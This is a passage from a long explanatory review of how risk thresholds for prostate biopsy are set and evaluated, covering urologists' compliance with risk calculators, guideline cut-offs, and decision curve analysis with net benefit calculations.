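| Total of 246 | 168 | 168 | 187 | 208 |

Fewer doctors treated when the benefit was small relative to the harm, as any threshold model predicts. The dual-process model was the most accurate overall, with odds of being right 2.61 times those of the expected utility model (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 4.08) and 1.75 times those of the regret model (1.11 to 2.77). The paper swaps these two odds ratios, but the confidence intervals show which comparison each belongs to.

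The table doesn't fully support Djulbegovic and colleagues' conclusion that physicians don't follow expected utility theory even after being told what it recommends. The expected utility column is identical to the number who treated, so the model predicted treatment in all six vignettes. It made the same prediction for every doctor because it used the same published values for everyone. A doctor who declined to treat because he thought the harms of treatment were worse than the literature suggests was maximizing his own expected utility, but Djulbegovic and colleagues count him as violating the theory.

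The regret model is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with personal values, so its better score may only mean that doctors' own values predict their decisions better than published averages do. The dual-process model beat the regret model by 21 decisions, 15 of them in one vignette, the leukaemia case with a low ratio. It also did worst in the easiest case, the embolism that all 41 doctors would have treated. A larger study with other diseases could easily rank the models differently.

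Little other evidence bears on this. Scarffe and colleagues found 68 articles that named a theory or method for thresholds other than plain expected utility. Six used dual-process theory, and only the 2014 study tested it against decisions. Djulbegovic is an author of 21 of the 68. Evidence on why thresholds differ is inconsistent. Five studies found that age made a difference and three found that it didn't. Scarffe and colleagues attribute this partly to studies that lack a clear idea of what a threshold is, but small samples could also produce the same pattern.

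### When urologists ignore the calculator

Between 2008 and 2011, eight urologists at five Dutch hospitals used the Rotterdam calculator with 443 men who had never had a biopsy. The calculator estimates the chance that a six-sample biopsy will find cancer of any grade, based on the man's PSA, a rectal examination and an ultrasound scan. The advice was to have a biopsy if the chance was 20% or more. According to *Compliance with biopsy recommendations of a prostate cancer risk calculator* (2012), men and their urologists followed the advice in 368 cases (83%). Of the 269 men at or above the 20% threshold, 257 had a biopsy, as did 63 of the 174 men below it.

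The biopsy rate jumped from 36% below the 20% cut-off to 96% above it. Because the advice also changed at 20%, the jump doesn't show that this was anyone's own threshold. But among men advised against a biopsy, those who had one anyway had a mean risk of 14%, compared with 9% for the rest. The size of the risk evidently mattered to some of these men or their urologists, who may have had thresholds below 20%.

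The reasons the urologists gave mostly don't show how bad they thought a missed cancer would be. In 49 of the 63 cases, the urologist cited a PSA of 3 ng/mL or more. The calculator had already taken the PSA into account, so a raised PSA was no reason to think the risk was higher than the calculator's figure. The urologists were probably following the older habit of doing a biopsy above a fixed PSA, or guidelines that still recommended it, or else they didn't trust the calculator.

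In 38 cases, the patient wanted certainty. This may reflect his values, since an unnecessary biopsy does less harm to a man who would be relieved to learn that it found nothing. Halving the harm in Vickers's example lowers the threshold from 10% to 5.3%. Or he may have believed that a biopsy would settle the matter, although it can miss a cancer.

A US study of another risk model, the 4Kscore, comes closer to observing thresholds because the urologists saw only a percentage, with no advice. The researchers added the risk bands later. The 4Kscore combines four blood proteins with clinical information to estimate the risk of high-grade cancer. *The 4Kscore® Test Reduces Prostate Biopsy Rates in Community and Academic Urology*, by Konety, Zappala and colleagues, reports the biopsy decisions of 35 urologists about 611 men with an abnormal PSA or rectal examination.

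| 4Kscore | Share of the men | Had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7.5% | 49% | 6% |
| 7.5% to 19.9% | 26% | 47% |
| 20% or more | 25% | 81% |

The risk at which half of the men had a biopsy was probably near the middle of the second band or a little above it. That is close to the 10% that doctors in New York named and well below the median of 25% from men at a urology clinic. But over half of the 611 men had already had a negative biopsy, which may have made them and their urologists less willing to repeat it. Konety and colleagues recruited the urologists from the manufacturer's database, starting with those who ordered the test most, so these urologists were probably less likely than most to distrust the model.

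In 69 of the cases, the urologist said that the score had made no difference, and the biopsy rate in those cases had no visible relation to the score. A regression on those cases would give no meaningful threshold. Urologists may also have had information that the model didn't include. Of the 15 men with a score under 7.5% who had a biopsy and a recorded result, two (13%) had high-grade cancer, although two cancers are too few to prove anything.

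### Refusals, lawsuits and money

Ignoring a risk calculator can be reasonable. *Outcomes of a Diagnostic Pathway for Prostate Cancer Based on Biparametric MRI* describes a hospital that recommended a biopsy if the calculator showed a risk of at least 20% or the MRI scan was suspicious. Of the 141 men who met both criteria, 89% had the biopsy, compared with 72% of the 60 with only a suspicious scan and 35% of the 105 with only a high calculated risk.

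The men in the last group had clear scans. The EAU reports a pooled sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 43% for MRI, and at those values a clear scan lowers a 25% risk of significant cancer to about 3%. A man with a threshold of 10%, or even 5%, should then refuse the biopsy. A researcher who looked only at the calculator's figures, and not at the scans, might instead conclude that most of these men had thresholds above 20%.

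Whether patients have a biopsy can depend more on how a health service organizes biopsies than on the patients' values. *Overview of Performance Indicators of Prostate Cancer Screening Trials* found that between 36% and 99% of men who were due a biopsy had one, depending on the trial. The figure was 86% in the large European trial and 45% in the American PLCO trial, which left the decision to doctors outside the trial. European and American men probably don't differ enough in how they feel about biopsies to explain that gap.

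Fear of lawsuits is harder to detect. If the prospect of being sued makes a missed cancer twice as bad for a urologist as for his patient, his threshold falls from 10% to 5.3%, exactly as it would if the patient himself dreaded a missed cancer twice as much. No regression on the urologist's choices can distinguish the two causes. A fee for each biopsy similarly lowers the threshold, by making an unnecessary biopsy less bad for the person who recommends it.

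Konety and colleagues acknowledge that urologists may have an incentive to biopsy any man with an abnormal PSA. The American urologists interviewed for *Perceived barriers to the adoption of active surveillance in low-risk prostate cancer* didn't name legal or financial pressures as obstacles, but they were discussing surveillance of known cancers, and people don't always admit to such motives. To separate these motives from values, researchers would need to record the urologist's own estimate of the risk before each decision and ask the patient separately what he wanted.

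### Cut-offs in risk models

People who choose a cut-off for a calculator or guideline also reveal a threshold, whether or not they mean to. The last column below shows the maximum number of unnecessary biopsies per cancer found that someone with that threshold would accept.

| Cut-off | Risk it corresponds to | Unnecessary biopsies per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 4Kscore | 7.5%, high-grade cancer | 12 |
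| Rotterdam calculator, Dutch study | 20%, any cancer | 4 |
| Rotterdam calculator, later retest | 10% or 4%, significant cancer | 9 or 24 |
| PSA density of 0.15 after a clear scan | 2.6% to 10%, high-grade cancer | 9 to 37 |

Konety and colleagues defend the 7.5% cut-off with a study of 12,542 Swedish men. Among those with a raised PSA but a score below 7.5%, fewer than 1% had metastases 15 years later. This gives a partial reason for the cut-off, based on a judgment that a 1% risk of metastasis is tolerable. But it doesn't weigh that risk against the harms of biopsy, so it would give the same cut-off however harmful biopsies were.

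Researchers have used several thresholds with the Rotterdam calculator without deriving any of them from stated values. *Reducing Biopsies and Magnetic Resonance Imaging Scans During the Diagnostic Pathway* (2021) retested the calculator on men from the PRECISION trial, after recalibrating it by shifting all its predictions to match the trial's cancer rate. A threshold of 20% for any cancer or 10% for significant cancer would have spared 28% of the 188 men in the standard group a biopsy and missed five significant cancers. About 48 unnecessary biopsies would have been avoided, or nearly 10 for each cancer missed, which a man with a threshold of 10% would just about accept.

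The researchers also tried a 4% risk of significant cancer as the threshold for having a scan, which would have avoided 35% of scans. A lower threshold makes sense for a scan because it does less harm than a biopsy. But they also used 4% for the targeted biopsy after the scan, which would have avoided 9% of biopsies and missed one cancer. Although targeted biopsy does less harm than standard biopsy, in the earlier example this lowered the threshold only from 10% to 7.8%.

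A clinic's cut-off can be a misleading guide to its values if the risk calculator is poorly calibrated. If a calculator gives a risk of 20% for men whose true risk is 10%, a clinic that wants a threshold of 10% true risk should set the cut-off at 20%. Anyone who inferred the clinic's values from that cut-off would think its threshold was twice as high as it is.

Other developers choose a cut-off that detects a fixed share of cancers. The EAU describes a calculator with a cut-off set to detect 95% of significant cancers among the men whose data were used to build it. In 946 other men, this cut-off would have avoided 22% of scans and missed 5% of significant cancers. The same 95% detection rate can correspond to quite different risk thresholds in different clinics, as can the false-negative rates in the Toronto survey.

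The PSA density cut-off of 0.15 has the weakest basis. Doctors use it to decide whether many men with a clear scan should have a biopsy, but Pellegrino, Tin and colleagues, in *Prostate-specific antigen density cutoff of 0.15 ng/ml/cc*, found no study that explicitly compared it with other values. A panel of UK experts had endorsed it in *National implementation of multi‐parametric magnetic resonance imaging for prostate cancer detection* because it was "proving to be useful", but allowed cautious centres to use 0.12 until better evidence was available.

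Pellegrino, Vickers and colleagues found no jump in risk at a PSA density of 0.15 in the records of 8,974 biopsies. They calculated that the risk of high-grade cancer at that density after a clear MRI scan ranges from 2.6% if MRI is very accurate to 10% if it is poor. For a biopsy threshold of 10% risk, which they assume rather than derive, the density cut-off should lie between 0.15 and 0.38, and they recommend at least 0.20. The man with a PSA density of 0.17 would have a biopsy under the old cut-off of 0.15 but not under theirs, although nothing about him or his values has changed.

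### Current guidelines

The 2026 European guideline has moved to a PSA density threshold of 0.20. The EAU recommends omitting the biopsy and monitoring PSA if the scan is clear, the density is below this threshold and the man has no family history of prostate cancer. It rates this recommendation as weak, a label it typically uses when the evidence is poor, the benefits and harms are finely balanced, or patients' preferences are uncertain or vary. The panel therefore acknowledges patients' values only as a reason for caution about the recommendation.

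The EAU's table of scan results and PSA densities implies a risk threshold for biopsy. The highest risk in any group marked "No biopsy" is 8%, and the lowest in any group marked "Consider biopsy" is 13%. The threshold therefore lies somewhere between the two, which fits both the guideline's description of 5% to 10% as an acceptable risk and the 10% threshold that Vickers and others use. However, the panel doesn't say in the guideline how much harm from biopsies it would accept to find one cancer.

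Disagreement about risk may matter more here than disagreement about values. The same guideline cites other studies in which 27% to 40% of men with a clear scan and a PSA density above a cutoff of 0.15 to 0.20 had significant cancer. In the EAU's table, the figure is 8% for densities from 0.15 to 0.20 and 18% for higher densities. If the 27% to 40% range applied to the man with a density of 0.17, he should have the biopsy at almost any threshold that Vickers and colleagues consider reasonable.

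The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) guideline similarly advises against biopsy after a clear, high-quality scan if suspicion is low, but it doesn't specify a level of risk, according to the Medical Independent (2026). When the scan is indeterminate, it recommends basing the decision on PSA density or other risk factors. Screening programmes are also choosing cut-offs for deciding who needs a scan. Five European pilot sites use either PSA density or the Rotterdam calculator to select among men with a raised PSA, and preliminary results suggest 40% to 60% fewer referrals, according to ecancer's *Research presented at international urology conference in London*.

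In the US guideline, Wei and colleagues say that no universally accepted definition of low or elevated risk exists, and they leave doctor and patient to judge together whether a particular risk is low. This agrees with the theory, in which the person deciding sets the threshold. They also advise using blood or urine markers only when the result would influence the decision about biopsy, which is the logic of Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. But they don't explain how a doctor should find out a patient's threshold. For a man with a clear scan, they recommend a biopsy if his risk is "elevated". Two urologists following the guideline could read that word differently and give him opposite advice, even if they agreed that his risk was 8%.

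## Evidence from patient cohorts: decision curves

Researchers who build a risk model seldom know the thresholds of the people who will use it. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) describes a way to compare models without choosing one threshold or measuring anyone's utilities. The method needs only each patient's predicted risk and whether the patient turned out to have the disease, which researchers already use to test a model. Researchers calculate how much good the model would do at each of many thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve.

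### Net benefit

The vertical axis of the curve shows net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

Here TP and FP are numbers of patients, not utilities as in the theory section, and n is the number of patients in the study. A patient counts as positive if his predicted risk is at or above pt.

The formula uses the threshold twice, as the cut-off for biopsy and, converted to odds, as the weight given to each unnecessary biopsy. The theory section showed that the odds at the threshold are H ÷ B, so at a 10% threshold the harm of an unnecessary biopsy is a ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer. The weight has to be the odds and not the probability, as an example with 100 men who all have a risk of exactly 10% shows. Someone with a 10% threshold is indifferent about biopsy at that risk, so biopsying all 100 should have a net benefit of zero, and 0.10 − 0.90 × 1/9 = 0. With a weight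 of 1/10, the net benefit would be 0.01, and the biopsies would wrongly appear worthwhile.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares the weight to an exchange rate. An importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars must convert one currency into the other to work out his profit. The paper applies this idea to 100 imaginary men with a raised PSA, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with cancer.

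| Threshold | Weight of an unnecessary biopsy | Net benefit, biopsy all | Net benefit, biopsy if marker positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.095 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.167 is as good as finding 16.7 cancers in every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The marker avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies and misses 3 cancers, or about 8.3 biopsies avoided per cancer missed. It is therefore worth using only for people with a risk threshold above 10.7%.

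### Reading the curve

A decision curve includes two reference lines, one for treating no one and one for treating everyone. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. The net benefit of treating everyone equals the prevalence (the proportion of patients with the disease) at a threshold of zero, and falls as the threshold rises because false positives are given more weight. It reaches zero where the threshold equals the prevalence, which is 25% in the marker example. A useful model must have a higher net benefit than the better of these two strategies, which is treating everyone at thresholds below the prevalence and treating no one at thresholds above it.

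If a model has the highest net benefit at every threshold that a reasonable person might hold, everyone with a threshold in that range should use it. If the curves cross within the range, as they do for the marker, the best strategy depends on the person's threshold.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, plotted a decision curve using biopsy results from 740 men with a raised PSA and no earlier screening. The biopsies found cancer of any grade in 192 of them. A model that combined age, a rectal examination, total PSA and the ratio of free to total PSA had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone at thresholds from about 10%, and a higher net benefit than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. At a threshold of 25%, the model's net benefit was 0.117, compared with 0.013 for biopsying everyone.

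When the usual practice is to biopsy everyone, it may be more natural to count the biopsies that a model avoids. The number avoided per man is the difference in net benefit multiplied by (1 − pt)/pt. Here it is 0.104 × 3, or 0.31, so using the model is equivalent to avoiding 31 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers.

### The same ranking as expected utility

Net benefit may look like a rough substitute for a proper decision analysis, but the two are the same calculation on different scales. Compared with treating no one, a strategy changes the outcome only for the patients it selects for treatment. Each true positive gains B, and each false positive loses H. The average gain per patient is therefore:

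expected utility of the strategy − expected utility of treating none = (TP/n) × B − (FP/n) × H

Now divide both sides by B. Since H ÷ B is the odds at the threshold, the right-hand side becomes the formula for net benefit:

net benefit = (expected utility of the strategy − expected utility of treating none) ÷ B

Vickers's worked example, with its threshold of 10% and data from a study of the 4Kscore, provides a check. B is 0.45, so his expected utilities for biopsying everyone and no one give a net benefit of (0.9161 − 0.8529) ÷ 0.45, or 0.140. Counting patients gives the same answer. About 22.6% of the men had high-grade cancer, and 0.226 − 0.774 × 1/9 is also 0.140. (The conversion printed in *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* subtracts the utility of a missed cancer, 0.35, instead of the expected utility of biopsying no one. That would give 1.26,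 which is impossible, because net benefit can't exceed the prevalence.)

The benefit of finding a cancer, B, is the same for every strategy at a given threshold, so dividing by B can't change which strategy comes out best. The resulting net benefit expresses a strategy's value as an equivalent number of cancers found, but doesn't show how much finding a cancer is worth.

### When a calculator does worse than no calculator

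Several prostate calculators have failed this test. *Prospective multi-institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators* (Nam, Kattan and colleagues, 2011) tested two, the Sunnybrook calculator from Toronto and the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT) calculator, on 2,130 men who had a biopsy at one of five centres. Both could rank the men by risk to some extent. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen man without it. For cancer of any grade, the AUC was 0.67 for the Sunnybrook calculator and 0.61 for the PCPT calculator, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

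Neither calculator added any clinical benefit at thresholds below 30%. At those thresholds, the calculators had to do better than biopsying everyone, because 41% of the men had cancer. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer should have had one without using either calculator. Just under half of the cancers were high-grade, so a 30% risk of any cancer corresponds to roughly a 14% risk of high-grade cancer. Doctors with the 10% threshold that the New York urologists named would therefore probably have gained nothing from either calculator.

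The model for the 740 men did much better, but its developers tested it on the same men whose data they had used to build it. Only 26% of those men had cancer, so there were also more low-risk men for the model to identify. All the men in Nam and colleagues' study had had a biopsy, so a doctor had presumably thought each man's risk was high enough to justify one. The calculators might have been more useful among all men with a raised PSA, including those whose doctors would not have recommended a biopsy.

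*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) explains such results with two conditions. A model beats treating no one if the disease rate among patients whose predicted risk is above the threshold is higher than the threshold, and it beats treating everyone if the rate among those below the threshold is lower than the threshold.

The proof of the second condition is short. A model differs from treating everyone only in the patients it spares. If a proportion r of them have the disease, sparing them loses r × B per patient and saves (1 − r) × H, which is a good exchange only if r is below pt. In terms of net benefit:

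gain over treating everyone = share of patients spared × (pt − r) ÷ (1 − pt)

This formula lets us judge a calculator from very little data. *A comparative effectiveness analysis of the PBCG vs. PCPT risks calculators* compares the PCPT calculator with one from the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group (PBCG) in 954 men. It reports how many men each calculator would have spared a biopsy, and how many of those men had significant cancer. The last column is calculated from those counts.

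| Calculator and threshold | Men spared | Significant cancer among them | Net benefit relative to biopsying everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPT, 10% | 336 | 80 (24%) | −0.054 |
| PBCG, 10% | 28 | 4 (14%) | −0.001 |
| PCPT, 30% | 748 | 207 (28%) | +0.026 |
| PBCG, 30% | 376 | 85 (23%) | +0.042 |

At a threshold of 10%, the PCPT calculator spares over a third of the men a biopsy, but 24% of those men had significant cancer. People with a 10% threshold would want every group with a 24% risk to have a biopsy. For them, using the calculator is as bad as missing 5.4 more cancers per 100 men without avoiding any biopsies. At a threshold of 30%, the calculator has some benefit. The PBCG calculator's small loss at 10% is based on four cancers and may well be due to chance.

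### Why the direction of the error matters

A model that underestimates risk puts some men below the threshold who belong above it. These men raise the cancer rate in the group that goes without a biopsy, perhaps so much that biopsying everyone would be better. Hoessly explains that this usually happens at thresholds below the prevalence. A model that overestimates risk brings low-risk men into the biopsy group, which lowers the cancer rate in that group. At thresholds above the prevalence, using such a model may be worse than biopsying no one.

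A calculator can rank patients well by risk and still get the size of that risk wrong. In a Swedish screening cohort described in *External Validation of the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group Risk Calculator*, the Rotterdam calculator ranked men better than the PBCG calculator, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.70. But 18% of the men had significant cancer, and the median predicted risk was 3.3% with the Rotterdam calculator and 20% with the PBCG calculator.

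More than three quarters of the men had a Rotterdam prediction below 10%. If a clinic with a 10% threshold had followed those predictions, it would have done better than biopsying everyone only if fewer than 10% of the men it spared had cancer, which would mean a rate above 42% among the rest. A calculator with an AUC of 0.74 probably could not separate the men that well. So although the Rotterdam calculator ranked men better, it would probably have been the worse choice for this clinic.

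The two conditions are less demanding than perfect calibration. Hoessly gives the example of a model that predicts a risk of 80% when the true risk is 90%, and 20% when it is 10%. Every prediction is wrong, but at a threshold of 50% the model still leads to the right decision for every patient.

A model can also be well calibrated overall but harm every subgroup. Hoessly imagines 50 men and 50 women, a threshold of 50%, and a model that again predicts a risk of either 80% or 20%.

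| Predicted risk | Men | Women | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10, with a true risk of 40% | 40, with a true risk of 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 40, with a true risk of 10% | 10, with a true risk of 60% | 20% |

The predictions are correct on average, and using the model is better than treating everyone or treating no one. But the men it selects for treatment have a risk of only 40%, so treating no men would be better, and the women it spares have a risk of 60%, so treating all the women would be better. A decision curve for the whole group does not show either problem. Prostate calculators are worth checking for this, since in the 954-man study the PCPT calculator would have spared 71% of the White men a biopsy at a threshold of 10%, but very few of the Black men.

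Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a line to the plot that shows the net benefit recalibration could achieve. For each threshold, they try every possible cut-off on the model's predictions and keep the one with the highest net benefit. The gap between this line and the ordinary curve is the net benefit lost to miscalibration. In their simulated data, the gap was large at thresholds from 10% to 60%. In a small study, however, choosing the best cut-off in hindsight would exaggerate the gain from recalibration.

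### Cut-offs chosen for the wrong reason

A decision curve takes the threshold as given and shows whether the model helps, but some researchers use it to find the threshold. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) has an example in which a model for cancer biopsy does better than the alternatives only at thresholds from 25% to 50%. If doctors' thresholds are around 10%, they should biopsy everyone, because using the model would do harm. The model's better results at higher thresholds are not a reason to recommend using it with a cut-off in that range.

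The highest point of the curve is also a poor guide to choosing a threshold. The net benefit of a well-calibrated model falls steadily as the threshold rises, so the curve is always highest at the far left, where everyone has a biopsy. A peak anywhere else comes from chance or miscalibration.

A recent MRI-based model has such a peak. In *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report net benefits of 0.374 at a threshold of 20%, 0.378 at 25% and 0.370 at 30%. They single out 25% as the best balance between avoiding biopsies and finding cancers, though they warn that it needs testing elsewhere. The net benefit rises between 20% and 25% because none of the 13 men with predictions in that band had a cancer of grade group 2 or above. If the predictions were right, about three of them should have had one. The peak therefore depends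 on the results of 13 men and is not evidence of how bad a missed cancer is.

Other researchers choose the cut-off that makes the model most accurate. According to *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019), maximizing the proportion of correct classifications treats false positives and false negatives as equally harmful, which for a well-calibrated model means a threshold of 50%. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) similarly distinguish a model's usefulness from its accuracy as measured by the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

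If the model is well calibrated, choosing the cut-off with the highest Youden index amounts to using the prevalence of cancer as the threshold. The index gives the same weight to 1% of the men with cancer as to 1% of the men without it, so each case counts more when cancer is rarer. The cut-off would be about 23% in the 4Kscore data and about 43% in Zhang and colleagues' patients. A man's threshold would therefore nearly double if he moved from the first clinic to the second, even if his preferences stayed the same.

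In traditional decision analysis, an analyst can also mistakenly combine one person's utilities with another person's cut-off. Vickers shows this with the 4Kscore data. His utilities imply a threshold of 10%, but an analyst can still use them to calculate the expected utility of the PCPT calculator with a cut-off of 25%. By that calculation, biopsying everyone is better than using the calculator, whereas the decision curve at 25% favours the calculator. The results differ because a 25% threshold suits people who think a missed cancer is 3 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and the utilities are those of people who think it is 9 times as bad.

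The mismatch can also make a poor model look good. At cut-offs of 2.5% and 5%, the PCPT calculator had a higher expected utility than a better-calibrated model based on free PSA. The calculator underestimates low risks, so men with a predicted risk of 5% have a higher actual risk, closer to the 10% at which these utilities favour a biopsy. This underestimation probably offset the error of setting the cut-offs too low. A decision curve rules this out by using the same number for the cut-off and the exchange rate.

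Even with a proper cut-off, researchers overestimate net benefit if they calculate it in the same patients they used to build the model. Vickers and colleagues note that a model with 20 random variables, built on 500 patients of whom 10% have the disease, will typically have an AUC of around 0.70 in those patients. They measured the effect on net benefit by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the 740 men and rebuilding the model in each. At a threshold of 25%, average net benefit was 0.130 in samples with 20 cancers and 0.122 in samples with 100, compared with 0.117 in the full data. Cross-validation, which tests each patient with a model built without his data, removed most of the excess.

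Zhang and colleagues corrected their AUC in a similar way, but calculated net benefit from uncorrected counts. The error is probably small, since their model has only four variables and the data included 112 significant cancers. The model's net benefit was 0.030 to 0.074 higher than that of a rule based on a PSA density of 0.15, a difference several times the excess that Vickers and colleagues found with 100 cancers. A more serious problem is that nearly all the patients from the two other hospitals had cancer, so their results can't show how the model would perform among men who still need to decide about a biopsy.

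### Is the gain worth another test?

In theory any increase in net benefit is worth having, but it also has to justify the work of collecting the information the model needs. Adding ultrasound findings to one prostate risk model raised its net benefit by 0.0114, equivalent to finding 1.1 more high-grade cancers per 100 men. Dividing 1 by 0.0114 gives 88, so the ultrasound is worthwhile if doctors would scan 88 men to find one more of these cancers.

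At a threshold of 10%, the same gain is equivalent to avoiding 0.0114 × 9, or about 0.10, unnecessary biopsies per man, which is roughly one for every 10 men scanned. Most people would probably find this description easier to judge than the first. Ten ultrasound examinations to avoid one biopsy may seem reasonable if the urologist does each one in the same visit, but less so if each requires a separate appointment and another probe in the rectum.

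Researchers can also include the burden of a test in the curve. In 2016, Vickers and colleagues suggested asking doctors how many patients they would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If doctors say 30 for MRI, the harm of a scan is 1/30, or 0.033, and the analyst subtracts that from the model's net benefit at every threshold. A gain of 0.0114 would not justify a scan with that harm. For a quick blood test, doctors might say several hundred, and then nearly any gain would justify the test.

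### Where the range comes from

The method replaces one threshold with a range, so somebody still has to choose the range, and that choice can change the conclusion. The marker in the earlier example is useless to people with thresholds from 5% to 10% and useful to those with thresholds from 11% to 20%. A researcher who chose a range of 5% to 10% would reject it, while one who chose 15% to 20% would recommend it to everyone.

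Before MRI became routine, Vickers and colleagues used risk thresholds of 5% to 20% for high-grade cancer. In the 2016 paper, they illustrate this range with the reasoning of a urologist whose own threshold is about 10%. He can imagine more aggressive colleagues doing biopsies at 6% or 7%, but thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%. About 5% of men aged 70 have high-grade cancer, and urologists don't biopsy all men of that age. He also thinks the risk of cancer should be higher than the risk of infection from a biopsy, which is about 4%. An older man, or one who dislikes medical procedures, might have a threshold of 15%, but the urologist can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%.

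In his argument about infection, he compares two probabilities without considering how bad the two events are. If an infection were as bad as missing a high-grade cancer, and biopsy had no other harms, the formula would give a threshold of 3.8%, close to his 5%. If an infection were a tenth as bad, the threshold would be 0.4%. For men of 70, he takes current practice as a guide to what practice should be. He bases his upper limit on what he can imagine patients doing, but at least half of the men surveyed at a urology clinic named a threshold above 20%.

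Vickers and colleagues don't think researchers need to consult patients about the range. They argue that patients should take part in decisions about their own care, but that a study of a model is about whether doctors should use it at all, and a range already allows for differences between patients. This is a good argument as long as the range is wide enough to include most patients, which nobody can know without asking some of them. If the clinic's patients meant what they said, a curve that stops at 20% leaves out much of the population it is supposed to cover.

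Other analysts have chosen different thresholds. In 2008, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues suggested 10% to 40% for cancer of any grade, reasoning that few men would demand a risk of 50% before agreeing to a biopsy. *Development and validation of a nomogram based on biparametric MRI PI-RADS v2.1* uses 10% to 20% for significant cancer, and *Diagnostic and Clinical Impact of Imaging Modality on PSA Density* uses 5% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues describe their thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30% as "clinically plausible trade-offs" but report no supporting survey of doctors or patients.

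The lowest threshold that Zhang and colleagues use is the highest that Vickers and colleagues would accept. Higher thresholds might be justified after MRI, for example if the cancers that a scan misses are less dangerous, but Zhang and colleagues don't argue this. A urologist with a threshold of 10% therefore can't tell from their results whether to use the model. The European guideline's table implies a threshold between 8% and 13%, so many clinics would be in the same position.

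*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* says that thresholds in general are often chosen ad hoc. There seems to be no count of how many published ranges are based on measured preferences, but it is probably a small minority. The surveys and utility studies could supply such ranges, but their results differ so much that the ranges would often have to be wide.

### Objections to net benefit

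Vickers and colleagues agree with critics that the exchange rate between cancers and biopsies is subjective, but reply that an analyst can vary it and see whether the conclusion changes. They also point out that measures without an exchange rate don't show whether to use a marker, and give the example of an imaginary marker with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 33%.

Millard and colleagues raise a more technical objection, about comparisons between one threshold and another. They set decision curves beside cost curves, which computer scientists developed for a similar purpose. One type, the Brier curve, plots a loss instead of a benefit:

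loss = 2 × [(1 − pt) × FN/n + pt × FP/n]

FN is the number of false negatives. At any single threshold, the model with the higher net benefit always has the lower loss, so both methods lead to the same choice of model. As the threshold rises, a decision curve keeps the benefit of a true positive at 1 while the harm of a false positive increases. A Brier curve instead keeps the sum of that benefit and harm constant, so the benefit falls as the harm rises.

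Neither assumption necessarily holds for prostate biopsy. Millard and colleagues explain that older men tend to have higher thresholds because they are more likely to have complications and have fewer years of life to gain. Finding a cancer is then worth less at higher thresholds, but a decision curve gives it a value of 1 at every threshold.

Suppose a clinic must choose one model to use for equal numbers of younger and older men. Model A is better for the younger men, and model B for the older ones. The utilities below are from the theory section, where changing the value of a missed cancer from 0.35 to 0.60 raised the threshold to 20%.

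| | Younger men: A is better | Older men: B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and harm | 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.20 and 0.05 |
| Threshold | 10% | 20% |
| Advantage in net benefit | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Advantage in Brier loss | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Advantage in expected utility | 0.0045 | 0.0030 |

Averaging either the net benefits or the losses would lead to choosing model B. But model A is better when judged by the utilities, because finding a cancer is worth more than twice as much to a younger man as to an older one.

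The usual reply is that a decision curve should be read vertically, comparing models at one threshold at a time. Millard and colleagues acknowledge this and agree that if one model is best at every relevant threshold, there is no need to add up results across thresholds. The reply fails when the curves cross and the clinic can use only one model, or when developers want a single score to optimize while training a model. Both cases require some information about B as well as the threshold, which again means measuring utilities.

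Models with the same net benefit can also differ in ways that matter to a clinic. At a threshold of 10%, a model that finds 20 cancers per 100 men with 45 unnecessary biopsies has a net benefit of 0.15. So does a model that finds 16 cancers with 9 unnecessary biopsies. By definition, a person with a threshold of exactly 10% is indifferent between them. But a hospital that can do only 30 biopsies for every 100 men referred can't follow the first model, which would require 65. Uriah Finkel made a similar point about limited budgets in a comment on Vickers's post. Millard and colleagues recommend also looking at the numbers of true and false positives, which are already in the net benefit formula.

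Finally, the calculation assumes that people act on the threshold they have chosen. Vickers and colleagues concede that this may not always happen, for example when an anxious doctor recommends a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. In the Dutch hospitals that tried the Rotterdam calculator, 36% of the men below the cut-off had a biopsy anyway. A decision curve would have counted all of these men as avoiding biopsy. Vickers and colleagues suggest adding studies of what doctors do, and how patients fare, once the model is in use.

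## Resampling studies: when one patient's risk estimate is uncertain

A decision curve shows how useful a model is across a whole group of patients, but the man with the 8% risk wants to know how far he can trust his own figure. It comes from 104 men, 8 of whom had high-grade cancer, and another 104 men would probably have given a different number. The range of risks compatible with the data is his uncertainty interval. Statisticians disagree about whether doctors should mention this interval to him, and some decision theorists think it should affect what he does.

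### How to see the spread

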